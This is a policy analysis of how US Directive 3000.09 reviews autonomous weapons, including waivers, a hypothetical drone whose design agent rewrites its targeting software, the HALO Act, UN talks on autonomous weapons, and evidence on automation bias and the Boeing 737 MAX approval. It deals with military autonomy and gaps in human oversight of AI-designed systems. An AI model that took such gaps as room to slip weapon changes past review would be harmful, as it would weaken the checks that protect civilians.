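Before formal development, the weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Formal development starts at Milestone B for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for smaller ones. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

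At the earlier approval, officials mostly judge a design and a set of plans. They must verify that the weapon will let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. The design must account for risks to people and things that are not targets and reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures. The officials also need a test plan, a preliminary legal review and plans to follow the Pentagon's principles for AI.

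Before a weapon is fielded, the senior reviewers must confirm that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to confuse it, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need adequate training and controls they can readily understand, someone must monitor changes that could cause failures, and lawyers must have finished their review.

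The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. It leaves "appropriate" undefined, so the officials decide what it means for each weapon. They must also make sure the risk of unintended attacks is down to "acceptable levels", for which the directive sets no figure. The safety standard's risk matrix is cruder, but an outsider can use it to check a rating.

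If an AI agent is helping with the design, a lot may change between the two approvals. Engineers do most of the detailed design after Milestone B, and an agent could rewrite the targeting software hundreds of times before fielding. The later approval covers the final design only if testers tried that version rather than one from a month earlier.

### How a waiver works

In cases of urgent military need, any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. The waiver can remove both approvals and the findings officials would otherwise have to make. It doesn't cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. The directive doesn't define "urgent" or say when a waiver expires.

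The Barrier Removal Board might also be able to waive the directive, and with it the review, because the directive is policy and not statute. It is unclear whether the board could do so without the deputy secretary.

### A new wing, then a new algorithm

Suppose the officials have approved a drone that searches 10 square kilometres of open desert for enemy tanks and attacks the first one it recognises. After the drone enters service, the manufacturer's design agent proposes longer wings, which would let it fly for longer and search 30 square kilometres.

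An approved weapon must go back for senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially and the change takes the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. The list does not include airframes, so the longer-winged drone probably needs no new senior review if the Army uses it in the same desert against the same tanks. Lawyers would still review the modification, and testers would check that it had not degraded any critical safety feature.

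The agent then rewrites the target-recognition software so that the drone can also find and attack air-defence trucks. That changes both the algorithm and the set of targets, so the new version has to go back to senior review twice, once before formal development and again before fielding.

| Change to the approved drone | New senior review? |
|---|---|
| Longer wings, same desert, same targets | Probably not |
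| Longer wings, and the Army now plans to fly over towns | Yes, because the environment is different |
| Software retrained on more pictures of the same tanks | Probably not, unless it works very differently |
| Software that also attacks air-defence trucks | Yes, because the targets are different |
| New software to defeat a new kind of decoy | Probably, if the earlier approval did not foresee such decoys |

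This list is only a rough guide to danger. Suppose the desert has two civilian vehicles per square kilometre and the software mistakes one in every 1,000 for a tank. If the drone sees $n$ civilian vehicles and misidentifies each with probability $e$, the chance of at least one mistake is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

The original drone sees 20 vehicles on a full search, so the chance is about 2 percent. With the longer wings it sees 60, and the chance rises to 5.8 percent. Retrained software that halved the error rate would lower the original drone's figure to 1 percent. The wing nearly triples the risk without a new review, while the software that halves it might need one. (The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that mistakes are independent of each other.)

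Longer wings could also affect the software's performance by letting the drone fly higher. If it flies twice as high, a tank covers only a quarter as many pixels in the camera's image, so the same algorithm has to recognise tanks from much less information.

The officials could deal with this by writing a maximum search area and altitude into the drone's first approval, since they already have to consider the area in which it will attack. A wing that took the drone beyond those limits would then be much easier to recognise as outside the approval's scope.

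The directive handles gradual change better because its baseline for a modified weapon is the version the officials approved. Someone still has to keep the approved version and test the modified one against it.

### The design process is mostly out of view

None of the findings the officials must make depends on whether an engineer or an AI agent designed the drone. The directive comes closest to addressing the design process when it applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI to the AI inside a weapon. The "traceable" principle requires relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of how developers made that AI, including "design procedures and documentation". If an agent wrote the recognition software, a reviewer could reasonably ask for the agent's records under this principle. The principle gives the reviewer no reason to ask how the agent designed the wing, because the wing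 contains no AI.

A newer Pentagon instruction on software is more specific. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes the rules, which took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and review it at least about as rigorously as human-written code. A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect safety. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, which would help an investigator rerun the agent.

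This means someone must approve the drone's new recognition software and record which model wrote it, even if the change is too small for senior review. The instruction covers only software, so it requires neither step for the wing.

Extending the senior review to everything AI designs would be a poor way to close this gap. An under secretary for policy has no special ability to judge a wing design, and reviewing large numbers of AI-designed brackets and casings would leave less time for weapons that choose their own targets. Safety boards are better placed to examine hardware. But for weapons that already go to senior review, officials could ask which parts of the targeting software AI wrote and who checked them. Programmes that follow the new software rules should already have much of this information.

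### Little public evidence of how the review works

The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many weapons have gone through the review, how many it has refused or how many have received waivers. The directive does not require it to publish any of this.

U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* adds a section on waiver notification to federal law, and the defence authorisation act for 2025 requires yearly reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. If the Barrier Removal Board waived the senior review under its own powers, it might argue that the notification rule did not apply.

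One official statement suggests that few weapons with AI have needed the review. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Taken literally, this means the military uses no weapon that AI makes autonomous. But the official was responding to a story about targeting doctrine and may have been thinking of software that advises commanders. The statement also does not cover autonomous weapons without AI or weapons still in development. The doctrine, revised in April, says the military may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

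In October 2026 GAO, the congressional auditor, reported on a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

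The officials who conduct the senior review must verify both monitoring and consistency with the responsible AI strategy. If the 10 projects GAO examined are typical, some weapons will reach the review without good answers on either point. However, GAO was not studying the senior review, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons.

### Too weak or too slow

Many complaints that the directive is too weak concern its scope. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. At present, if such software picks a target and an officer clicks to accept it, the missile then fired counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from the senior review, even if the officer had only a few seconds to look. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s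 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also finds that people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, but argues that updating the definitions would be enough.

Another criticism, reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, is that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. That is fair, but the directive does require rigorous tests of any AI in a weapon, including a search for unexpected behaviour. It leaves the methods and minimum standards to other offices, so the quality of the tests depends on what those offices write and how many staff they have.

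Some critics worry more about the update to the directive than about its present text. EPIC, a privacy organisation, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the June memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights while speeding up the adoption of AI. A directive revised to fit that memorandum could be looser than the current one.

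The pressure to decide faster on autonomous weapons comes mainly from inside the Pentagon and began before Hegseth's tenure. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that a plan to field thousands of cheap drones could force earlier decisions on lethal autonomous weapons. Project Agincourt has since added to the pressure.

A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, which covers only counter-drone equipment, gives an idea of the pace he wants. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes its main points. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need. If an official does not answer a request within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's office. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and anyone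 who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

The senior review has no deadlines, so a programme could wait indefinitely for one of the three signatures. A time limit would be reasonable if an unanswered request went to the deputy secretary instead of counting as approved. The rule on signed explanations would be more useful if it also applied to approvals, because an investigator is more likely to need the reasons for an approval.

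Nobody has published how long the review takes, so it is hard to judge whether it is slow. Publishing the number of reviews each year and their average length would help to settle this. Even if the review is slow, many of the most urgent weapons, such as those that protect bases from drones, may be exempt. The complaint about scope is better supported, because the exemptions are public.

### What the HALO Act would change

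The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, would put much of the directive into law. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the bill on 8 June 2026. It keeps the two approvals, the same senior officials and most of the findings. It contains no waiver, and because it would be a statute, neither a defence secretary nor the Barrier Removal Board could set it aside.

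The bill would tighten the rules on modified weapons by requiring an approved weapon to return for review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "materially differ", even if the change arguably stayed within the scope of the earlier approval. The desert drone's retrained software would be more likely to need a review. Its longer wings still would not need one, because the bill keeps the existing list of changes, which does not include wing length.

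The exemptions would also shrink. Defensive weapons would lose their exemption if they might fire over densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. A semi-autonomous weapon would be exempt only if it was incapable of acting autonomously, whereas the directive considers how the military intends to use it. The change could affect drones that need only a software update to start choosing their own targets.

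Schiff's bill would also bar an armed drone that loses contact with its operator from selecting and attacking targets that no operator had chosen beforehand. This could be a serious restriction, because jamming is one of the main reasons for making drones autonomous. But the wording seems to let an operator choose a whole class of targets, such as tanks, before launch. If so, the desert drone could still find and attack targets after losing contact, and the restriction would achieve much less.

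The Pentagon would have to identify an accountable commander for every attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed to choosing the target. That would make it harder to blame the AI. But if a drone hit a farmhouse because its new wing cracked, that commander might have known nothing about the wing, and the people who approved it would not be named.

The bill applies indirectly to design software. It would ban the Pentagon from using AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to anyone's safety, and its definition of AI includes systems used on the department's behalf. That would seem to include a contractor's design agent. But the bill exempts autonomous systems that are not weapons, and a lawyer could argue that the agent is one of these. The planned whistleblower protections are clearer. They would cover people who use AI for military purposes, which should include an engineer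 who thinks a casing designed by an agent is unsafe.

Some clauses need redrafting. One loosens the rules for fast-acting defences when they are unlikely to hurt anyone, but it lists "unmanned aircraft systems" among the exempt systems, when the drafters probably meant defences against them. Another would make the Pentagon immediately stop using any weapon that fails a review of existing systems, yet it also requires a justification for continuing to use that weapon.

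The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and does not appear to have passed either chamber. In July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress on rules in this area, but it is unclear whether they draw on Schiff's bill. But the committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would also create a command for robotic systems with authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, so the organisation that wants the drones could also oversee their tests. If the HALO Act has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Schiff will have to introduce it again.

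## UN talks on autonomous weapons and responsibility at the design stage

The Pentagon's directive applies only to the US military. Governments discuss international rules on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts certain kinds of weapons and now has 128 member states. The treaty's full title refers to the use of weapons, and the talks have focused much more on how soldiers use autonomous weapons than on how engineers design them.

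The CCW has separate protocols that states can choose to join, including one that bans fragments X-rays can't detect and one that bans blinding lasers. The fragment rule depends on how a weapon injures people, so it applies to a plastic warhead casing whether an engineer or an AI agent chose the plastic. A protocol on autonomous weapons would depend on whether a weapon can choose its own targets, so it wouldn't apply to a weapon just because an AI designed its casing.

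According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the member states agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts met informally in each of the next three years. A formal expert group then took over. Decisions need consensus, so a single state can block them. The German magazine Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that an attempt to restrict the weapons failed in 2021 because of opposition from Russia, the United States and others. The American delegation preferred a non-binding text clarifying what international law already requires.

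### The 2019 guiding principles

In 2021, the member states were able to agree on recognising eleven guiding principles from 2019. Two of the principles concern design.

Under one principle from the UN talks, people must keep responsibility for decisions to use a weapon, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States should consider this across the weapon's entire life cycle, including its design. For example, engineers who build a seeker that attacks before its operator can react make it hard for the operator to be responsible for the attack. But the principle covers responsibility for using the weapon, not for design details such as the thickness of a fin.

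The other principle calls for risk assessment and mitigation in the design, development, testing and deployment of emerging technologies in any weapon system. Read literally, "any" includes weapons without autonomy. However, the technology must be "in" the weapon, and a steel casing contains no emerging technology even if an AI agent designed it. A lawyer could argue that the AI's contribution is in the casing's shape, but the principles came from a group whose subject was autonomous weapons. The principles are also not binding, and the US safety standard already requires a more detailed risk assessment for an ordinary missile.

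### What the experts agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the member states asked the expert group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the possible contents of an agreement that might or might not be legally binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the result to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

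The elements start with a description of the weapons they cover. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft, described these as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. On the last day of the September session, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group had considered and rejected wording based on a system's primary function or the purpose it was designed for.

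This choice matters if AI writes the software inside a weapon. Suppose engineers ask a design agent for code that keeps the two-soldier missile locked on a chosen drone when the drone passes behind a tree. The agent's code works, but it can also pick a new drone if the first one disappears. Nobody intended to build an autonomous weapon, so a rule based on purpose might not apply, but a rule based on capability probably would if somebody noticed what the code could do.

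The group also excluded weapons that attack a specific group of targets if people chose that group. On this point the elements would treat the anti-drone missile much as US policy does, and the origin of its airframe would again make no difference.

The elements affirm that the law of war applies to the weapons they cover, and they require "control and human judgment" over those weapons. They also include measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. According to ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft required testing in realistic and variable conditions.

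The requirement most relevant to design software changed repeatedly. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the latest draft had dropped a duty to make the effects of these weapons adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use. Similar wording had returned by July, but some delegations still argued in September that the terms had no agreed meaning in the law of war. In his summary after the adoption, the chair mentioned only a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects.

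The older wording would have been more useful for a seeker with code written by an AI agent. Engineers might understand the seeker's effects from tests alone, but they could hardly trace its behaviour to its causes without the agent's records.

The chair deleted a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records his explanation on 3 September. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Brazil expected later talks to settle the issue.

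Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations. It added that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require states to share source code or training data. If other states read the elements the same way, a foreign government worried about AI-written code in a seeker could not use them to demand to see that code.

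### Two more years of talks

The CCW holds a Review Conference about every five years. The latest was due to run from 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva, but negotiations continued past 4 a.m. on the 21st, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Several formal meetings had been cancelled earlier in the week because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

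The conference gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an agreement. The group can also recommend what legal form the agreement should take, including a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). States that want a treaty had asked for more. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) lists seven that proposed negotiations on a set of rules: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues.

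Estimates of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. At the conference, nearly 100 countries pushed for quick adoption of a binding treaty. In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 66 of them members of the CCW. Under the consensus rule, even the support of 163 states is not enough.

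Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding commitments. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide how people control them. Türkiye went further, saying that the group's work should not become the basis for a treaty. China's position is harder to classify because it supports developing rules for new technologies within the CCW, but in September it asked only for a next step that everyone could accept.

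The Red Cross wants a treaty and considers the elements a good start. It would add a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that target people, because such weapons could easily attack civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would also limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus carrying troops can become a lawful target, but it might be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon finds it.

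The second proposal could restrict the anti-drone missile. Many armies fly the same small quadcopters as farmers and photographers, and these are arguably military only because of how people use them. If so, soldiers could let the missile select among purpose-built attack drones but would have to select each quadcopter themselves.

### Which proposals would cover an AI-designed airframe

Almost none of the proposals would apply to a missile that flies only at the drone its operator picked, even if an AI agent designed its airframe and its fins might crack in the cold, as in the farmhouse case.

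| Proposal or position | What it covers | Would it cover this missile? |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 guiding principles | Emerging technologies in weapons | Arguably, but they are not binding |
| September 2026 elements | Weapons capable of choosing and attacking targets | No |
| Negotiations proposed by seven states | Autonomous weapons | No |
| Additions proposed by the ICRC | Autonomous weapons that target people or objects not military by nature | No |
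| Ban proposed by Human Rights Watch | Autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control | No |
| Russia's view that existing law is enough | All weapons | Yes, but only under the rules that already exist |

The Article 36 duty to review new weapons applies whether or not a weapon is autonomous, so the rules cited by states that oppose a treaty are the ones that matter most for this missile. Autonomous weapons raise problems that a metal fin does not, so this is not a good argument against a treaty on them. But even if the talks produced a strict treaty in 2028, it would do little to address concerns about AI-designed airframes.

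The manufacturing paragraph that the chair deleted would probably not have helped either. It was part of a text about autonomous weapons, so it would presumably have covered factories that make those weapons, not factories that print airframes for ordinary missiles.

### What the Global Commission recommends for design

A broader proposal comes from the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, a group of experts that the Dutch government set up in 2023. The commission's *Responsible by Design* (2025) covers all kinds of military AI and mainly argues that developers should build in legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage.

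The commission wants structured design, development and testing throughout an AI system's life. It says engineers should build the system so that its human operators keep ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions, and that the people who develop and use it should be trained to make informed decisions. It also wants governments to write national policies to guarantee human responsibility, identify the points where someone needs to step in, and give companies incentives to comply.

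These recommendations could cover a design agent in a missile factory, which is an AI system with a military use. Its "operator" would be the engineer who runs it. Leaving her responsible for critical decisions could mean that she sets the scoring rule, checks a sample of the rejected designs and decides when to stop the search. The points for intervention could come before the search, at down-selection and before the final test.

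The commission's principles do not state this explicitly, and "operators" usually means soldiers. Its recommendations follow the life cycle of an AI system, and a design agent's life cycle may end years before the missile enters service. A government that adopted them would still need a rule to keep the agent's records for as long as the missile is in use. The recommendations are also voluntary.

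The commission does call for one binding commitment, to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Williams draws a similar line between designing warheads and deciding to use them. The commitment would still allow laboratories to let AI propose a change to a warhead.

### Human control and a cracked fin

Campaigners often argue for "meaningful human control" over weapons. The phrase has no agreed definition, but it roughly means that people understand what a weapon will do, can limit where and when it acts, and can step in. The campaign Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with such control.

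That may be right, but control over use is not enough to prevent harm from a bad design. Suppose, using invented numbers, that soldiers fire the missile 1,000 times in cold weather. They pick the wrong target 30 times, and a fin cracks in 20 other firings. Perfect human control would prevent the 30 mistakes but not the 20 cracked fins. In one of those 20 firings, the operator identified the drone correctly, checked the area and fired for a good reason, but the missile hit the farmhouse.

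Human control can reduce the damage in some cases. An operator might be able to destroy a missile that veers off course, if it still responds. A commander who knows that the fins crack below −20 °C can refuse to fire on colder days, but will know this only if engineers tested the fins in the cold and passed on the results. Blaming the operator because she was "in control" would be unfair, and if nobody earlier in the process could have known about the flaw, there may be a responsibility gap.

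Human control also depends on design. Nobody can call off a missile that has no radio link, and an AI agent told to save weight might remove the link. Human Rights Watch's proposed ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control would cover an autonomous weapon with this flaw. The elements' testing requirements might also reveal flaws in an autonomous weapon's targeting code before soldiers use it. These design rules are useful, but they apply only to autonomous weapons, not to parts such as fins on other missiles.

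### Why the talks may be the wrong place for design rules

Diplomats have good reasons not to add design methods to the agenda. The talks have run since 2014, and the expert group took three years to agree on non-binding elements. In January 2026 the chair was already urging delegations not to suggest new ideas, according to the disarmament monitoring project Reaching Critical Will. The paragraph that touched on manufacturing was dropped in the final week, and Türkiye's statement suggests that some states would resist any measure that covered their laboratories or factories.

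A proposal to regulate design software would give every state with an arms industry another reason to object. It would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors can see whether a missile has a seeker but not whether AI designed its fins. Delegates, who have already spent years debating what counts as an autonomous weapon, would also have to agree on which programs to regulate, since software that optimises shapes is common in civilian engineering too.

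Leaving design out of the UN talks matters less because legal reviews and national safety standards already cover AI-designed hardware, and governments can improve these without the consent of 127 other states. For example, a country could require its contractors to disclose when software proposed a casing and to keep the rejected designs.

When the expert group returns to traceability, which is already within its subject, it could still ask states to keep the kind of records of AI-written targeting code that the Pentagon's new software rules require. Each state could hold its own records, which would avoid Türkiye's objection to sharing source code.

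## How well reviewers catch errors: design-team experiments and the Boeing 737 MAX

National safety and legal reviews cover AI-designed hardware, but they prevent harm only if reviewers notice flaws in a design. Weapons programmes have published almost nothing about how often reviewers do. The evidence comes mainly from experiments with engineers and doctors, and from investigations into the Boeing 737 MAX, a passenger aircraft that US regulators approved with a fatal flaw.

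### Engineers working with AI suggestions

In an early experiment, teams whose members worked apart designed truss bridges, which are frameworks of bars joined in triangles. Some teams had help from a deep-learning system, and the researchers abruptly changed the problem partway through. Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021), in *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, found that the AI helped low-performing teams before the change but hurt high-performing teams throughout. Carnegie Mellon University's summary, *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, says that the teams with AI started ahead, then lost their lead and sometimes fell behind. It says that mental overload and misplaced confidence hurt the high-performing teams.

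The AI in that experiment was primitive by current standards, and the result may not generalize. A follow-up, *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022), found that teams with AI performed better, coped better with disruptions and explored more options. The 2021 study is still a useful warning that adding AI to a good team can make it perform worse.

A newer experiment is closer to what engineers do in down-selection. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students to pick the best AI-generated drone for jobs such as monitoring wildfires. Twenty-nine were drone hobbyists and 127 were taking an engineering design course. The drones came from AircraftVerse, the public collection that SRI used to train its small language model. Each student chose from sets of 2, 8 and 16 drones, and saw every set as pictures, as performance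 figures and as both.

The students did best with the numbers alone. In the two-drone problem, about 97 percent picked the better drone when they had only numbers, 65 percent when they had numbers and pictures, and only 11 percent when they had only pictures. These percentages are calculated from the reported distribution of answers. The better drone looked odd, and more than a third of the students who had chosen it from the numbers switched to the conventional one when they saw the numbers and pictures together.

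The pictures may not have misled the students. "Better" meant a higher score based on simulated flight performance and cost, and the simulator may not have captured vibration, crosswinds or ease of repair. A student who rejected the odd drone because it looked hard to repair would have been marked wrong but might have been right about a real drone. The experiment measures agreement with the simulation, but a reviewer may be most useful when she disagrees with it.

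The students were also less accurate with 8 or 16 drones than with 2. Some of that drop is expected, because a random guess is right half the time with 2 drones and one time in 16 with 16. The sets also belonged to different problems. Xu and colleagues still sensibly recommend showing people fewer designs at once and letting them judge the numbers before they see pictures. Nobody could compare the thousands of initial options for Aires Tide this way.

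Engineers can also make a mistake before the software proposes anything. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) follows up on a study in which mechanical designers using a commercial generative design tool for the first time often failed to produce workable parts, although they knew the task and were familiar with design software. When designing a bracket for a ship's engine, they commonly specified the loads or the surrounding obstacles poorly, or misjudged the finished options. If the engineer leaves out a load, all the options will be too weak in the same way.

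*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, on six kinds of computer-aided design task, such as turning an engineering drawing into a 3D model. It found recurring failures and concluded that professionals still need to check the results.

Reviewers sometimes catch errors well. In *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026), a physicist worked through the design of a particle detector with an AI model and corrected several of its mistakes, including an estimate that was off by a factor of two and a circular argument about monitoring an instrument. The physicist's questions improved the analysis. But an account like this can include only the errors that someone caught, so readers can't tell from it how many were missed.

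### When the machine answers first

To find out how many errors people miss, researchers have to plant some. Medical researchers have done this to study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little checking.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

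Experience helped, but the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures show how strongly a wrong answer can influence an expert who sees it first. They don't predict how often radiologists make mistakes in a hospital, because the product was fictional and the researchers chose its error rate. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised study in which doctors showed the same bias with a real language model.

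The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Checking a missile casing takes far more effort than correcting a label.

Asking the AI to explain its advice may not help reviewers much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can make people trust wrong recommendations more. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. Whether AI helps a design reviewer therefore depends heavily on how often it is right about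 the designs.

Some researchers doubt that automation bias is so strong in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer, or gave experts tasks unlike their own. When experts did a realistic version of their own job, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent.

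An engineer who has to sign off on a missile design might do better than the volunteers because she has a strong reason to check it. But she will also work with the same software for years. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, cites research in which experts became less vigilant because the automation was reliably right, and regained their vigilance when its reliability varied. She may therefore find it harder to stay alert for the design agent's rare mistakes as the agent improves.

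Natali et al. (2026) found that groups relied less on AI than individuals did, and that discussion with other people improved performance more than AI did. This is encouraging for safety boards and design reviews, as long as their members bring different information to the discussion.

### The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX went through an elaborate approval process involving many qualified people. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. There is no sign that AI designed any part of the aircraft, but the approval process went wrong in ways that could easily recur with AI-designed weapons.

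Both crashes involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled near a stall, when the wings start to lose lift. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

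The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that airliners rarely meet. On 30 March 2016, about a year before the aircraft's approval, Boeing managers approved a redesign that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees.

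The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign regulators, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the expanded low-speed role. Anyone who relied on those documents would have been judging the earlier, milder version of the system.

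Boeing and the committee disagree about what the FAA knew. About three hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew. Boeing says that it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff observed the new version in test flights. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned the wider range, but found that Boeing did not emphasize MCAS much.

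That was partly deliberate. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. Boeing also did not tell the FAA about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". No rule specifically required the company to share this.

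The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. By November 2016, it had handed over 79 of the 91 certification plans. It initially kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December it accepted one and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, but at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017.

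Information about MCAS went to separate groups within the FAA, so few people could see how it fitted together. FAA and Boeing staff wrote 88 issue papers on unusual or difficult features of the MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS. The international panel found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the project (Insurance Journal, 2019). In a later audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

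Boeing had already put a safer version of MCAS on the Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the controls. A reviewer who knew about the tanker could have asked why the airliner had less protection. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the MAX for its return to service, it listed the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and MCAS's repeated commands as the second.

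After the first crash, an FAA draft report found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no violations of FAA rules. The international panel warned that a complex aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe. It recommended that regulators assess how each change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew.

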